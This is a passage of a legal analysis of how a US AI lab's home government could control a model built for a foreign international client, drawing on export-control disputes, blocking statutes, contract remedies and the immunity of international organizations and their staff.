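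Moving the data gave Europe a say in the Treasury's access to it because SWIFT was a Belgian company and the Treasury had relied on SWIFT's data centre in Virginia. A US lab that moved its client's files to Switzerland would still control them from California. The EU also had a parliament that could refuse consent, whereas the members of a treaty organization would have to agree among themselves before bargaining with Washington.

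### When encryption helps

A lab cannot hand over readable files if only the client can decrypt them, and the CLOUD Act does not require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data. If the client encrypted old test results before storing them with the lab and kept the keys at its seat, the lab could give American authorities only unreadable files and records of who had stored them and when. The client would lose the data, however, if it lost the keys. The World Health Organization tried adding its own layer of encryption to a cloud service, but the Joint Inspection Unit reports that it was removing the layer because of the extra cost and complexity.

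Encryption helps much less during a training run. Ordinary chips have to work on decrypted numbers, so the training data and the weights are readable in the computers' memory throughout the run, which may last months. The engineers who operate those computers can copy both. The client's questions are exposed in the same way when the lab hosts the finished model.

Some newer chips offer partial protection through confidential computing. They keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, and they let the client verify which program is running before releasing its keys. This suits running a finished model with a fixed program better than it suits development, where engineers keep changing the code and need to see intermediate results to debug it. The client would have to inspect every change, and it hired the lab because it lacked that expertise. Fully homomorphic encryption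 lets computers process data without decrypting them, but it is far too slow for training a frontier model.

The home government may also object to the client holding the keys. If a British lab offered this arrangement and received a notice like Apple's, it would have to restore its own access or stop offering the service.

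## What happens when the client or the host state objects?

A lab can receive conflicting orders from two governments. In the invented example, the US might forbid the lab to send a new version of the model to Europe while the host state orders it to deliver. Governments gave companies conflicting orders like these several times during the Cold War, and in the best-known cases the objecting country usually got the goods delivered. But in those cases the company, its workers and the finished goods were already in that country. A host state would find it much harder to protect an American lab with most of its staff in the US.

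### Trailers for China

In December 1964 Fruehauf-France agreed to supply the French truck maker Berliet with trailer equipment, which Berliet planned to export to China. The US banned nearly all trade with China and applied the ban to foreign companies that Americans controlled. An American company owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France and held five of its eight board seats. When the US Treasury learned where the equipment was going, it ordered the American parent to stop the contract.

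Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's summary of *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, and cancelling would have exposed the company to more than five million francs in damages. More than 600 people in France would have lost their jobs if the company had collapsed.

The three French directors took the dispute to a French commercial court, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and complete the contract. In 1965 the Paris court of appeal upheld the decision. The judges relied on a French doctrine that lets courts overrule majority shareholders who act against the company's interests. They did not need to decide whether the US had the right to regulate a French company.

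The Treasury accepted the result. It reasoned that the American parent did not control the company while the administrator was running it, so there was nobody to punish. Corcoran notes in *The Trading with the Enemy Act* that the US had apparently never tried to enforce this embargo directly against a foreign subsidiary. It preferred to act against the subsidiary's American shareholders, but in this case the French court had taken the decision away from them.

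A court in the host state could do the same only if the lab worked through a local company. If the lab employs its 100 people at the seat directly, an administrator has no separate company to run, and a European court cannot replace the directors in California.

### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981, the US restricted American companies' exports of equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline. This stopped General Electric from shipping rotors that European companies needed for the pipeline's compressors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In June 1982, the US extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence.

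European governments resisted the second step. Britain ordered four companies not to comply. France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a Texas company's subsidiary that was due to supply 21 compressors. The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982) reported that opposition politicians said the requisition might be illegal. Three of the compressors left for the Soviet Union on 26 August.

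The US responded quickly, according to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984). Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked one of its own hearing officials to bar Dresser France from all trade in American goods and technical data. The official signed the order that day. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas technology. In September and October it imposed similar bans on companies in Italy, Scotland and West Germany that had helped supply turbines.

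President Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November, after the Europeans agreed to consider stricter enforcement of the allies' joint controls on strategic exports. The companies regained their American trading rights, and no US court had ruled on whether the ban on foreign companies was lawful.

European companies could ship turbines containing rotors that General Electric had delivered before the first ban, but they could not get the rotors still in the US, so they needed someone in Europe who knew how to make them. In its *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, the CIA thought the most likely solution was for the French company Alsthom-Atlantique to produce 40 rotors to General Electric's design.

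### The Sensor judgment

Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company with an American owner. It had agreed to sell geophones, instruments used to search for oil and gas, to a French company for delivery to the Soviet Union. When Sensor refused to deliver them because of the June 1982 rules, the buyer sued in The Hague, and the judge ordered Sensor to deliver.

Sensor argued that the American ban was force majeure, an event beyond its control that excused it from performing. According to *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations* (Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, 1983), the judge rejected this defence because Dutch law governed the contract and the American rules could not take effect without a valid ground for applying them to a Dutch company.

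The judge considered several possible grounds for applying the US ban to Sensor. A treaty between the two countries prevented the US from treating Sensor as American merely because it had an American owner. The US could not rely on its right to protect its own security, because it had imposed the ban for reasons of foreign policy. The exports would have no direct, unlawful effect inside the US, since the goods did not come from there. Brunsvold and Bagarazzi point out that the judge did not consider whether Sensor had made the goods with American technical data.

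An order to a US lab would be much harder to dismiss. The lab is incorporated in the US, so the nationality argument that failed against Sensor would succeed. The government would probably also cite national security, as it did in June 2026. A European judge could still doubt that the weights' American origin lets the US control the copy at the seat. According to Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, courts in Hong Kong and The Hague had refused to accept American control over goods based on their origin once the goods had landed in another country. This argument would help the client keep its copy, but it would not free the lab from an order about the next version.

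### Weights in Europe, weights in California

Suppose the US forbids the lab to send the client any new version or explain how to make one, and the host state objects.

| Part of the project | What the host state can do | What the US can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the client's servers at the seat | Stop anyone from removing or disabling them | Forbid the lab to update them |
| 30 foreign persons at the seat | Let the client hire them | Bar them from dealing in American technology |
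| 70 other lab employees at the seat | Order the lab to keep serving the client there | Punish the lab, and any of the 70 who break the ban |
| Weights and 200 employees in the US | Protest or retaliate, but not compel delivery | Stop the delivery through the lab |

The client keeps a working model. If all 30 foreign persons join its 50 staff, it has 80 people to maintain the model, down from the 350 who worked on the project. The host state's law would let them use whatever they already knew, but they could still face US penalties for using American technology.

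The model weights already at the seat are like the turbines that already contained rotors, and the next version is like the rotors still at General Electric. The client's position is a little weaker than this comparison suggests, because a gas turbine remains useful for decades, whereas a frontier model can fall behind within months. To replace the lab, the client would need a counterpart to Alsthom-Atlantique, another developer outside American control that already had comparable skills and enough computing power.

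A host state that orders a lab to defy Washington may leave the lab to face the consequences. In 1982 the British government denied responsibility for what might happen to companies that obeyed its instructions.

### Can the lab say that another state forced it?

US courts sometimes excuse a company for breaking American law if a foreign government compelled it to do so. The defence developed mainly in competition cases. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a federal court held that oil companies were not liable for an illegal boycott because Venezuela had forbidden them to supply a particular refiner. The court reasoned that companies have no choice when a government orders a trade practice within its own territory.

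The American Law Institute's 2018 Restatement leaves the defence to the judge's discretion. To qualify, the company must be likely to face severe penalties abroad and must have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. Even then, the judge might reduce the American penalty rather than waive it.

Dresser tried this defence in 1982. It said France had compelled the shipment and that its employees would have faced civil and criminal penalties for refusing. The US government replied that Dresser France had not tried to get out of the French order and had encouraged France to issue it. The controls ended before a court could decide who was right.

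A lab in the same position would therefore have to be careful about asking the host state for help. If its executives requested an order requiring them to deliver, an American judge might conclude that nobody had really forced them. The lab would be safer if the client asked for the order and the lab opposed it.

The defence works best for conduct inside the country that gives the order. It might protect lab employees who repaired the model at the seat because the host state required them to. It would give little protection to a manager in California who sent a new version to Europe, since the American ban applies where she acts and the host state cannot arrest her there.

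### Balancing the two countries' interests

Judges can also consider foreign interests through comity. The leading case on documents held abroad is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987). After an aircraft crashed in Iowa, injured people sued the two French state-owned companies that had made it and asked for their documents. The companies objected that a French law made it a crime to hand over such documents except through the procedure in an international treaty.

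The Supreme Court held that American courts did not have to use the treaty procedure and could order the companies to produce the documents despite the French law. But it told judges to consider several factors first:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the US
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far each country's important interests would suffer if it lost

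These factors could help a client if an American court demanded its test results from the lab. The client could argue that the results came from Europe, that the request was too broad and that the US could ask the organization directly. These arguments would help less if the demand concerned national security. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that refused to give prosecutors records about a company suspected of financing North Korea's weapons programme. The banks said Chinese law forbade them to comply, but the court thought the American interest was stronger.

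An export order is even harder to challenge in this way, because Commerce can issue one without a judge's permission. The 2018 export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging agency decisions, but a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The pipeline companies could not get quick relief either. Judges rejected three requests for emergency orders and one for a longer injunction. Brunsvold and Bagarazzi found that companies seeking such orders face an especially heavy burden when the case affects foreign policy. They estimated that a final ruling could easily take six or seven months. In that time, the client might miss two new versions of the model.

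### Laws against obeying foreign orders

A blocking statute forbids companies from complying with certain foreign laws. It gives a company a legal reason to resist a foreign government, but exposes the company to penalties from both governments.

The EU's main blocking statute is Regulation 2271/96. Article 5 forbids compliance with listed American laws, which JD Supra describes as covering sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Article 4 bars EU authorities from recognizing foreign court or administrative decisions that enforce these laws, according to Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022). Article 6 lets people recover damages for losses these laws cause them. Companies can ask the European Commission for permission to comply, but a mere risk of economic loss is not enough to get it, according to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice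 on Case C-124/20*.

The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-124/20* (2021) explains how the ban works in a contract dispute. Telekom Deutschland provided phone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. After the US restored sanctions on the bank in 2018, Telekom ended all the contracts early, without giving reasons or asking the Commission for permission. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the US.

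The Court held that the ban applies even if no American official has told the company to comply. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if it appears to be obeying the American sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive. If it cannot, a national court can cancel the termination, unless this would cause the company disproportionate loss. The Court left the German judges to weigh Telekom's possible losses in the US against the purpose of the regulation. They could also consider that Telekom had not asked for permission.

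This regulation would not currently help the client against an American order on AI exports, because the EAR are not on the list. The Commission can add laws, as it did in 2018 when the US restored its Iran sanctions. But adding all of the EAR would disrupt the many European companies that routinely follow those rules, so the Commission would probably look for a narrower measure.

The regulation also covers EU companies and people working in the EU, but not an American company that only has a branch there. If the seat were in the EU and the Commission listed the American rules, the 100 employees at the seat could break EU law by obeying those rules, even though their employer in California would be free to obey them. If the lab served the client through an EU subsidiary, the regulation would cover the subsidiary too. The subsidiary could then make Telekom's argument about disproportionate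 loss, which would be stronger if its parent depended on the US for most of its staff and computers.

China has similar rules and began to enforce them more actively in 2026. On 2 May, its commerce ministry used rules from 2021 for the first time to forbid compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order applies to Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and to foreign nationals in China.

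In April the Chinese government had also issued broader regulations against what it considers unlawful foreign jurisdiction. It first used them in May, against an EU investigation of the security equipment company Nuctech. On 19 August it used them again, forbidding anyone to comply with or assist an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com. According to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026), the commerce ministry complained that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China.

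The penalties under the April regulations can fall on individuals. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), they include fines, limits on sending data abroad and restrictions on leaving the country. If the project had its seat in China, an American engineer there who obeyed an order from Washington might not be allowed to go home. If the lab were Chinese, Beijing could use the same regulations to stop it from cooperating with investigators in the client's host state.

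### What the client can claim from the lab

If the lab obeys its home government and fails to deliver, the client's claim depends on whether the contract excuses the lab. Many international contracts have a force majeure clause that covers government orders. Brunsvold and Bagarazzi give a sample clause that lets either side end the contract once a law has made performance illegal for 120 days.

Suppose the client pays $300 million in advance for three equally priced versions of the model, and the US blocks the third. Another lab would charge $180 million to produce it. If the order excuses the first lab from delivering it, the client can normally recover the $100 million it paid for that version but must bear the extra $80 million itself. If it does not, the client can also claim the $80 million, and perhaps other losses, unless the contract limits damages.

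An order does not automatically excuse the lab, which may have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen or avoided the problem. A lab that signs a contract after June 2026 can hardly claim that such orders are unheard of. The lab may also have to try to get a licence. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model contract rules that arbitrators often consult, generally put that duty on the party whose country requires the permission.

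The place of performance can matter too. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a court may give effect to the law of the country where a party has to perform the contract, if that law makes performance illegal. An American order would therefore be a stronger excuse under a contract to train a model in California than under one to maintain a model at the seat. The regulation does not bind arbitrators, but many would consider the same question.

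Even if the client wins, it gets money rather than the model. It could collect from the lab's bank accounts or other property in Europe. To collect in the US, it would need American courts to enforce the award, and they might refuse to punish the lab for obeying a national-security order.

### Can the client sue the home state?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and contract rights can count as property. The Supreme Court has held that this protection covers foreign owners, at least for property in the US. But an order that merely prevents the lab from performing its contract is usually not a taking.

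*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) is the case closest to the client's position. Omnia had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused to compensate Omnia because the government had taken the steel and had only frustrated the contract. By the same reasoning, the client would have no claim if the US used a priority order to fill the lab's computers with military work.

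Brunsvold and Bagarazzi thought that companies harmed by the 1982 rules might have a better case than Omnia, because those rules applied specifically to companies with American technology licences. But they acknowledged that a federal appeals court had recently doubted whether blocking a contract could ever be a taking. A client could make a similar argument if an order singled out its contract with the lab. Its claim would be stronger if the government seized weights that the client owned.

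In 1985, after the pipeline dispute, Congress protected existing contracts from new foreign-policy controls unless the president certified a serious and direct threat to American strategic interests. The protection did not cover national-security controls, and Congress replaced the statute in 2018.

Suing the US in the host state would probably fail, because countries are generally immune from each other's courts when they exercise government powers such as export control. The client could bring a claim under international law if the US had broken a promise in the project's treaty and had accepted the authority of a tribunal to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice could not hear it as an ordinary lawsuit, because only states can be parties to lawsuits there.

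## What does immunity protect an international organization's own staff from?

A client that employs its own scientists can claim immunity for them. Immunity stops national courts and officials from using their legal powers against an organization or its staff. Immune staff must still obey the law, but if they break it in the course of their work, no court can try them unless the organization agrees.

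### Where immunity comes from

Most immunity comes from treaties. Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the UN whatever immunities it needs for its work in every member state, and the United Nations (1946) set out the details in a convention. In 1947 the UN General Assembly recommended that the founding treaties of future specialized agencies, which are separate organizations linked to the UN, likewise include little about immunity and refer to a shared convention instead. The Union of International Associations' *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) notes that governments have often used the two conventions as models when inviting a new organization to set up its headquarters.

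The organization normally signs a headquarters agreement with its host state as well, covering practical matters such as when the police may enter the building. Some countries also grant immunity by statute, which their legislatures can repeal.

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and a headquarters agreement binds only the host state. The invented client's agreement with its European host would protect its staff from the courts there, but a prosecutor in California could ignore it. Some lawyers argue that international custom obliges every state to respect an organization's immunity, but national courts disagree about this. The US has joined the 1946 convention but not the one for the specialized agencies, so those agencies rely mainly on an American statute there.

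### The organization, its building and its staff

Section 2 of the 1946 convention gives the UN itself immunity from "every form of legal process", so nobody can sue it without its consent. Even if it consents, a plaintiff who wins cannot seize its property to collect. Suppliers still have a remedy because section 29 requires the UN to provide another way to settle contract disputes, usually arbitration.

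Section 3 makes the UN's premises inviolable, so local police cannot enter them without permission. A similar clause would protect the invented client's copy of the weights from a raid by the host state. It would not protect the lab's offices in California, even while the client's staff were working there.

Staff have narrower protection. Under section 18, they are immune for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, which lawyers call functional immunity. An engineer on the UN's staff could not be sued over a report she wrote for the organization, but she could be sued for crashing her car on holiday. Police investigating the crash could search her apartment, though any UN documents there would remain inviolable. Section 19 gives the Secretary-General and the assistant secretaries-general the wider immunity of diplomats, which also covers most of their private lives.

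The convention also exempts the UN from restrictions on exporting "articles" for its official use. If the client's treaty copied this clause and the US joined the treaty, the client might claim the right to take model weights out of California without a licence. But the negotiators of 1946 were presumably thinking of physical goods, and the clause would not cover weights that the lab itself exported.

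### Independence and waiver

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise not to try to influence them. If the client's treaty had the same rule, an American engineer on its staff would have to refuse a request from the US government to delay a new version of the model, but the lab's engineers would have no such duty.

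The rule depends partly on the staff's loyalty. The organization can dismiss an engineer who secretly takes instructions from her government, but immunity does not stop her from helping it willingly. A client that replaced the lab with 300 of its own employees would still have to guard against this.

Staff members cannot waive their immunity themselves, because it exists for the organization's benefit. Under section 20, the Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive a staff member's immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The Security Council decides on any waiver for the Secretary-General. The staff member's home government has no say unless it has influence over the person who decides. In Forethought's plan, the US has a majority of the votes, so the other members would want to know who could appoint or overrule the project's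 director.

### What American law gives, and how the president can take it away

The International Organizations Immunities Act, a 1945 American law in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, protects the archives of organizations the president has designated. It normally covers only organizations that the US takes part in, so Congress had to make an exception for the European Space Agency, which the US has not joined. Without a similar exception, the act could not protect a client that the US did not take part in.

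The president can withhold or limit an organization's benefits based on its work. He can also revoke its designation for abuse "or for any other reason". Presidents have granted only partial benefits to Interpol and to Intelsat, on which Forethought based its plan. A client that relied on the act alone would therefore depend on the goodwill of its contractor's home government.

Staff of a designated organization, including American citizens, are immune for official acts that fall within their functions. According to the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*, they qualify only if the organization has given the Secretary of State their names and the Secretary has accepted them. The Secretary can also declare a staff member's presence in the country undesirable, and that person loses the law's benefits after a reasonable time to leave.

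In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the US Supreme Court narrowed the protection that the act gives to organizations themselves. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank group, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nearby farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington over the plant's pollution. The act gives organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, which was almost absolute in 1945, but a 1976 statute lets people sue foreign governments over some commercial activities connected to the US. The court held, by seven votes to one, that an organization's immunity changes along with that of foreign governments.

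The corporation warned that such lawsuits would let one member country's courts second-guess decisions that all the members had made together. This concern resembles the worry about a home government's power over a lab. The Court called the corporation's concerns inflated, because the act sets only default rules and a founding treaty can grant more immunity, as the treaties of the UN and the International Monetary Fund do. The farmers and fishermen eventually lost because their claim was mainly about events in India.

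The ruling matters more to a client that hires an American company, because the contract might well count as commercial activity connected to the US. If the client's treaty granted no wider immunity, the company could probably sue the client in California for an unpaid bill. Protection against criminal charges is also uncertain. In 2023, in a case about a Turkish state-owned bank, the Supreme Court held that the 1976 statute does not give foreign states immunity from prosecution. A designated organization facing charges would have to rely on older, vaguer rules made by judges.

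### Officials, experts and contractors

The 1946 convention also protects experts on mission, who perform tasks for the UN without being on its staff. They have functional immunity for words and acts in the course of the mission, and they keep it after the mission ends. Section 22 also protects them from arrest during the mission and makes their papers inviolable. In these respects they have more protection than ordinary staff.

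| Person | Immunity from legal process | Immunity from arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General and assistant secretaries-general | As for diplomats | As for diplomats |
| Other UN staff | Official acts | Only for official acts |
| Expert on mission | Acts in the course of the mission | Throughout the mission |
| Employee of a contractor | None | None |

### A Romanian expert in Romania

Two disputes have tested whether an expert's immunity applies against the expert's own government. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian. A UN human rights body asked him in 1985 to write a report on young people's rights. He did not come to Geneva to present it in 1987, and Romania said he had suffered a heart attack.

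Mazilu managed to send letters to the UN saying he was willing to travel, but that the authorities had refused him a travel permit and were putting strong pressure on him and his family. UN telegrams did not reach him, and the UN's office in Bucharest could not find him. When the UN asked to send someone to see him, a Romanian diplomat replied that this was an internal matter between a citizen and his government.

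Romania argued that an expert has no immunity in his own country and that his protection begins only when he starts a journey for the UN. The International Court of Justice unanimously rejected this on 15 December 1989. It held that a mission need not involve travel, and that experts can rely on their immunity against their own state unless that state validly reserved the right to refuse it when joining the convention. The US reservations about its own nationals concern taxes and national service, not immunity from lawsuits or prosecution.

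The Court's opinion was only advisory, and Romania had refused in advance to be bound by the Court on such questions. Mazilu had already sent out his report in instalments through various channels, and the UN circulated it in July 1989. Romania responded that his illness had left him intellectually incapable of writing it. Riots against the government broke out a day or two after the Court's opinion, according to a chronology from the United Nations (1990). The regime fell within a week, so nobody can know whether it would have complied with the opinion.

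### A Malaysian expert in Malaysia

The UN had appointed Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, to investigate threats to the independence of judges. In a 1995 magazine interview, he said there were complaints that powerful business figures could manipulate Malaysia's courts. Companies and lawyers filed four defamation suits against him in Malaysia, seeking a total of 280 million ringgit (more than $100 million at the time).

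The Secretary-General found that Cumaraswamy had spoken as a UN expert and was therefore immune. The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) recounts that Malaysia's foreign minister gave the trial court a certificate that omitted this finding, in effect leaving the judge to decide. The judge treated the Secretary-General's note as a mere opinion and let the case continue. Malaysia's highest court refused to hear an appeal, calling Cumaraswamy "an unpaid, part-time provider of information".

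In April 1999 the International Court of Justice decided by 14 votes to one that he was immune. It held that national courts may set aside the Secretary-General's finding of immunity only for the most compelling reasons, and that a government must pass such a finding on to its courts. The courts must also settle the question of immunity first, because an expert who has to go through a whole trial loses most of the benefit of immunity. This time both sides had agreed to treat the opinion as decisive.

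Malaysia's government then gave the opinion to its courts, but a court registrar refused to dismiss one of the suits, according to Malaysiakini's *Param's UN immunity appeal judgment postponed*. A judge reversed the refusal in July 2000. The last plaintiffs applied to withdraw in 2001, about four and a half years after the first suit.

Both governments were parties to the convention, but neither respected it at first. The cases suggest that immunity works slowly against a determined home state, and much better where that state's courts eventually accept it. But the lab's engineers have nothing comparable to the right that the UN could assert for both experts.

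### Could the client call the lab's engineers experts?

The Court's reasoning in Mazilu's case may help the client. The Court said that experts may be paid, have a contract and work over a long period, because their status depends on "the nature of their mission" and not on their administrative position. It also noted that the UN had used experts for technical assistance. In written comments, the U.S. State Department (1989) had itself argued that people in Mazilu's position were experts on mission. An engineer whom the client chose by name and sent to inspect a model might qualify as an expert on mission if the client's treaty had a clause like section 22 and the US joined the treaty.

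Expert status is harder to apply to 300 people who build a model under their employer's direction. Experts have immunity so that they can work independently, but the lab's engineers answer to managers who are subject to American law. Immunity for the engineers would not protect the lab, so the US could still fine it or order it to take them off the project. The 1945 American statute protects only representatives, officers and employees of an organization, so the client could not use it to protect outside experts.

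A service contract normally rules out any special status for the supplier. Under the UN's standard terms, a supplier is an independent contractor, and its staff do not become UN employees or agents through the contract. This protects the UN from responsibility for a supplier's mistakes, but it also weakens the supplier's claim to share the UN's immunity.

### Can a lab borrow its client's immunity?

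American courts have occasionally let a company share a foreign government's immunity. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), a US security firm was guarding a wife of the Saudi king in California. One of its guards, Nyla Butters, asked for a temporary post in the command centre. Her supervisors were willing to give it to her, but Saudi officers refused because she was a woman. She sued the firm for discrimination. A federal appeals court held that the firm was immune because it had followed Saudi Arabia's orders, but said it would not have been immune if it had made the decision itself.

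A different appeals court took a stricter approach in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2021). WhatsApp accused NSO, an Israeli company, of using WhatsApp's messaging service to put spyware on about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it was immune because its customers were foreign governments. The court held that the 1976 statute determines which organizations and companies can claim a foreign state's immunity. Under that statute, it ruled, a private company that is not part of the state does not qualify, whatever its customers do with its product. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in 2023.

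Both cases concern foreign states, not international organizations. The lab could argue that *Jam* makes this difference irrelevant, since a designated organization has the same immunity as a foreign government and its contractors should be treated like a government's. But the NSO ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where many leading labs are based, and under its reasoning a private lab would not qualify for immunity whether its client was a state or an organization.

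Even *Butters* would probably not protect the lab from its own government. The firm in that case used its client's immunity to defend against a claim by a private employee. A lab that disobeyed a US export order would be asking a US judge to excuse an American company from US law because an international client had told it to break that law.

### A subpoena, an order and a prosecution

Suppose that the US has joined the client's treaty, that the treaty copies the 1946 convention, and that the engineers in the following cases are American citizens.

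Suppose an American grand jury wants an engineer to testify about how the organization trained its model. If she is on the organization's staff, the question concerns her official work, so she cannot answer without the organization's permission. The organization could refuse, or it could let her answer only a few questions about a suspected theft. If she works for the lab in California, she has to testify or risk jail for contempt. Moving to the organization's seat would not necessarily help her, because a federal court can order a US citizen abroad to come home and give evidence.

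Suppose an American agency then demands a copy of the weights. If it sends the order to a member of the client's staff, she has to refuse, and the agency cannot lawfully punish her for refusing or search the client's servers. If it sends the order to the lab, the lab has to hand over the copy it holds in California, unless the weights belong to the client and a court accepts that they are immune even while the lab holds them.

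Finally, an engineer at the seat explains a controlled training method to a Brazilian colleague without the required licence. Under US law, a deliberate export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. If she is on the client's staff and her manager asked her to explain the method, she has a strong claim to immunity. The head of the organization could certify that doing so was part of her job, and under the Cumaraswamy opinion an American court would have to give that finding great weight.

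People mainly need immunity when someone accuses them of breaking the law, so it would have little purpose if, as a prosecutor might argue, breaking export law could never be part of anyone's official functions. But American courts limit what counts as official work. In 1978 a federal court in New Jersey allowed the trial of two Soviet citizens on the UN's staff who had bought secret papers on anti-submarine warfare, because spying was not among their UN duties. An engineer who sent the training method to a friend at another company would be in much the same position.

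If the engineer works for the lab, she has no immunity, whether she gave the talk because the client asked her to or sent the method to a friend. A certificate from the client would at most persuade a judge to give her a lighter sentence.

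## How can a home government still reach an organization that employs immune staff?

Suppose the client in the invented example drops the US lab and hires 300 scientists at its European seat. With the right treaty, they would be immune from American courts for their official work. But the US government could still pressure the Americans among them, forbid American companies to supply the organization, or stop funding the organization itself. Immunity gives little protection against these steps because none of them requires a court to try a member of staff.

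### Loyalty checks at the United Nations

In the autumn of 1952, a US Senate committee questioned Americans on the UN's staff about communist activities. Several refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed them.

President Truman made the checks systematic in January 1953 with Executive Order 10422. The US government investigated American citizens who worked for the UN or had applied to, and told the Secretary-General if it found reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty to the United States. The order left the decision about the job to him, though he knew the US paid about a third of the UN's budget. Lie also let FBI agents fingerprint and question staff inside the headquarters, which American officials could not have entered without permission. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, ended that arrangement.

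Immunity did not help the dismissed staff, because nobody had sued or prosecuted them. They appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, an internal court for employment disputes. In August 1953 it ruled for 11 of 21 Americans, holding that it was not serious misconduct to claim a constitutional right before a committee of one's own country. It ordered the UN to reinstate four of them, but Hammarskjöld chose to pay them compensation instead. The US opposed paying the awards, about $180,000 in all, until the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay them.

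Peter Duberg, an American at UNESCO in Paris, ignored the loyalty questionnaire and refused to appear before the American loyalty board. UNESCO's director-general, who was also American, then declined to renew his contract. In 1955 the tribunal that heard UNESCO's employment disputes overturned the decision, ruling that the head of an international organization must not help one member carry out its domestic political policy.

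The checks continued until 1986, when a federal court in Pennsylvania held them unconstitutional. A government could get some of the same effect today without a formal programme. An American engineer who hopes to do classified work later will need a security clearance, and the officials who grant it can ask what she did for the organization. If she says the organization's rules forbid her to answer, they can deny the clearance.

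### The detention of Interpol's president

A government can also arrest its nationals when they come home. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organization in Lyon, and a vice-minister of public security in China. He flew to China in late September 2018 and disappeared. His wife, who was in France, reported him missing, and Interpol asked the Chinese authorities where he was. On 7 October the authorities announced that he was under investigation, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison for taking bribes.

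Interpol's agreement with France could protect Meng in Lyon, but it did not bind China. Even a treaty binding China might not have helped, since taking bribes was not part of his work for Interpol. His wife has said that the case was political. A government that wants to punish someone for their work at an organization can look for an offence unrelated to that work.

Meng was unusually exposed because he still held a post in the Chinese government. A scientist with no such post could stay away from China, although her family might still live there.

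### Why do Americans at the IAEA have separate permission?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power. Its American staff have functional immunity, but US nuclear rules also expressly permit them to do their jobs.

American law forbids anyone under its authority to take part, even indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without authorization from the Department of Energy. The department's rules, 10 CFR Part 810, give this authorization in advance to full-time employees of the IAEA, and to others working for the agency if the State Department or the Department of Energy has sponsored or approved their work.

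This permission would be unnecessary if immunity already exempted Americans at the agency from the nuclear rules, so its existence suggests that American officials think the rules bind them. The drafters may also have wanted to spare inspectors any doubt, since the US supports their work. The rules are not evidence that the US ever meant to prosecute inspectors.

The permission is safer for an engineer than immunity alone, because she does not have to persuade a judge that her work was official, and her employer cannot take the permission away by waiving her immunity. But the department may suspend or revoke an authorization, and a consultant who is not a full-time employee needs approval from American officials before she starts. American staff of an AI project would currently have no comparable standing permission under the export rules.

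### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The US is not one of its 125 member states. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. The US says the court has no authority over nationals of countries that never joined.

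In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people involved in such cases at the International Criminal Court (ICC). These sanctions freeze a person's property held by Americans or in the US and forbid Americans to do business with them. The US first sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and then judges and deputy prosecutors. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). By October the ICC counted 13 judges and prosecutors under sanctions.

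These officials have immunity in the Netherlands, and no American court has tried them. The sanctions affect them through banks and other companies that depend on the US. American employees of the court are in a harder position because they can break US law just by working for a sanctioned colleague. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's American staff had been warned that they risked arrest if they went home.

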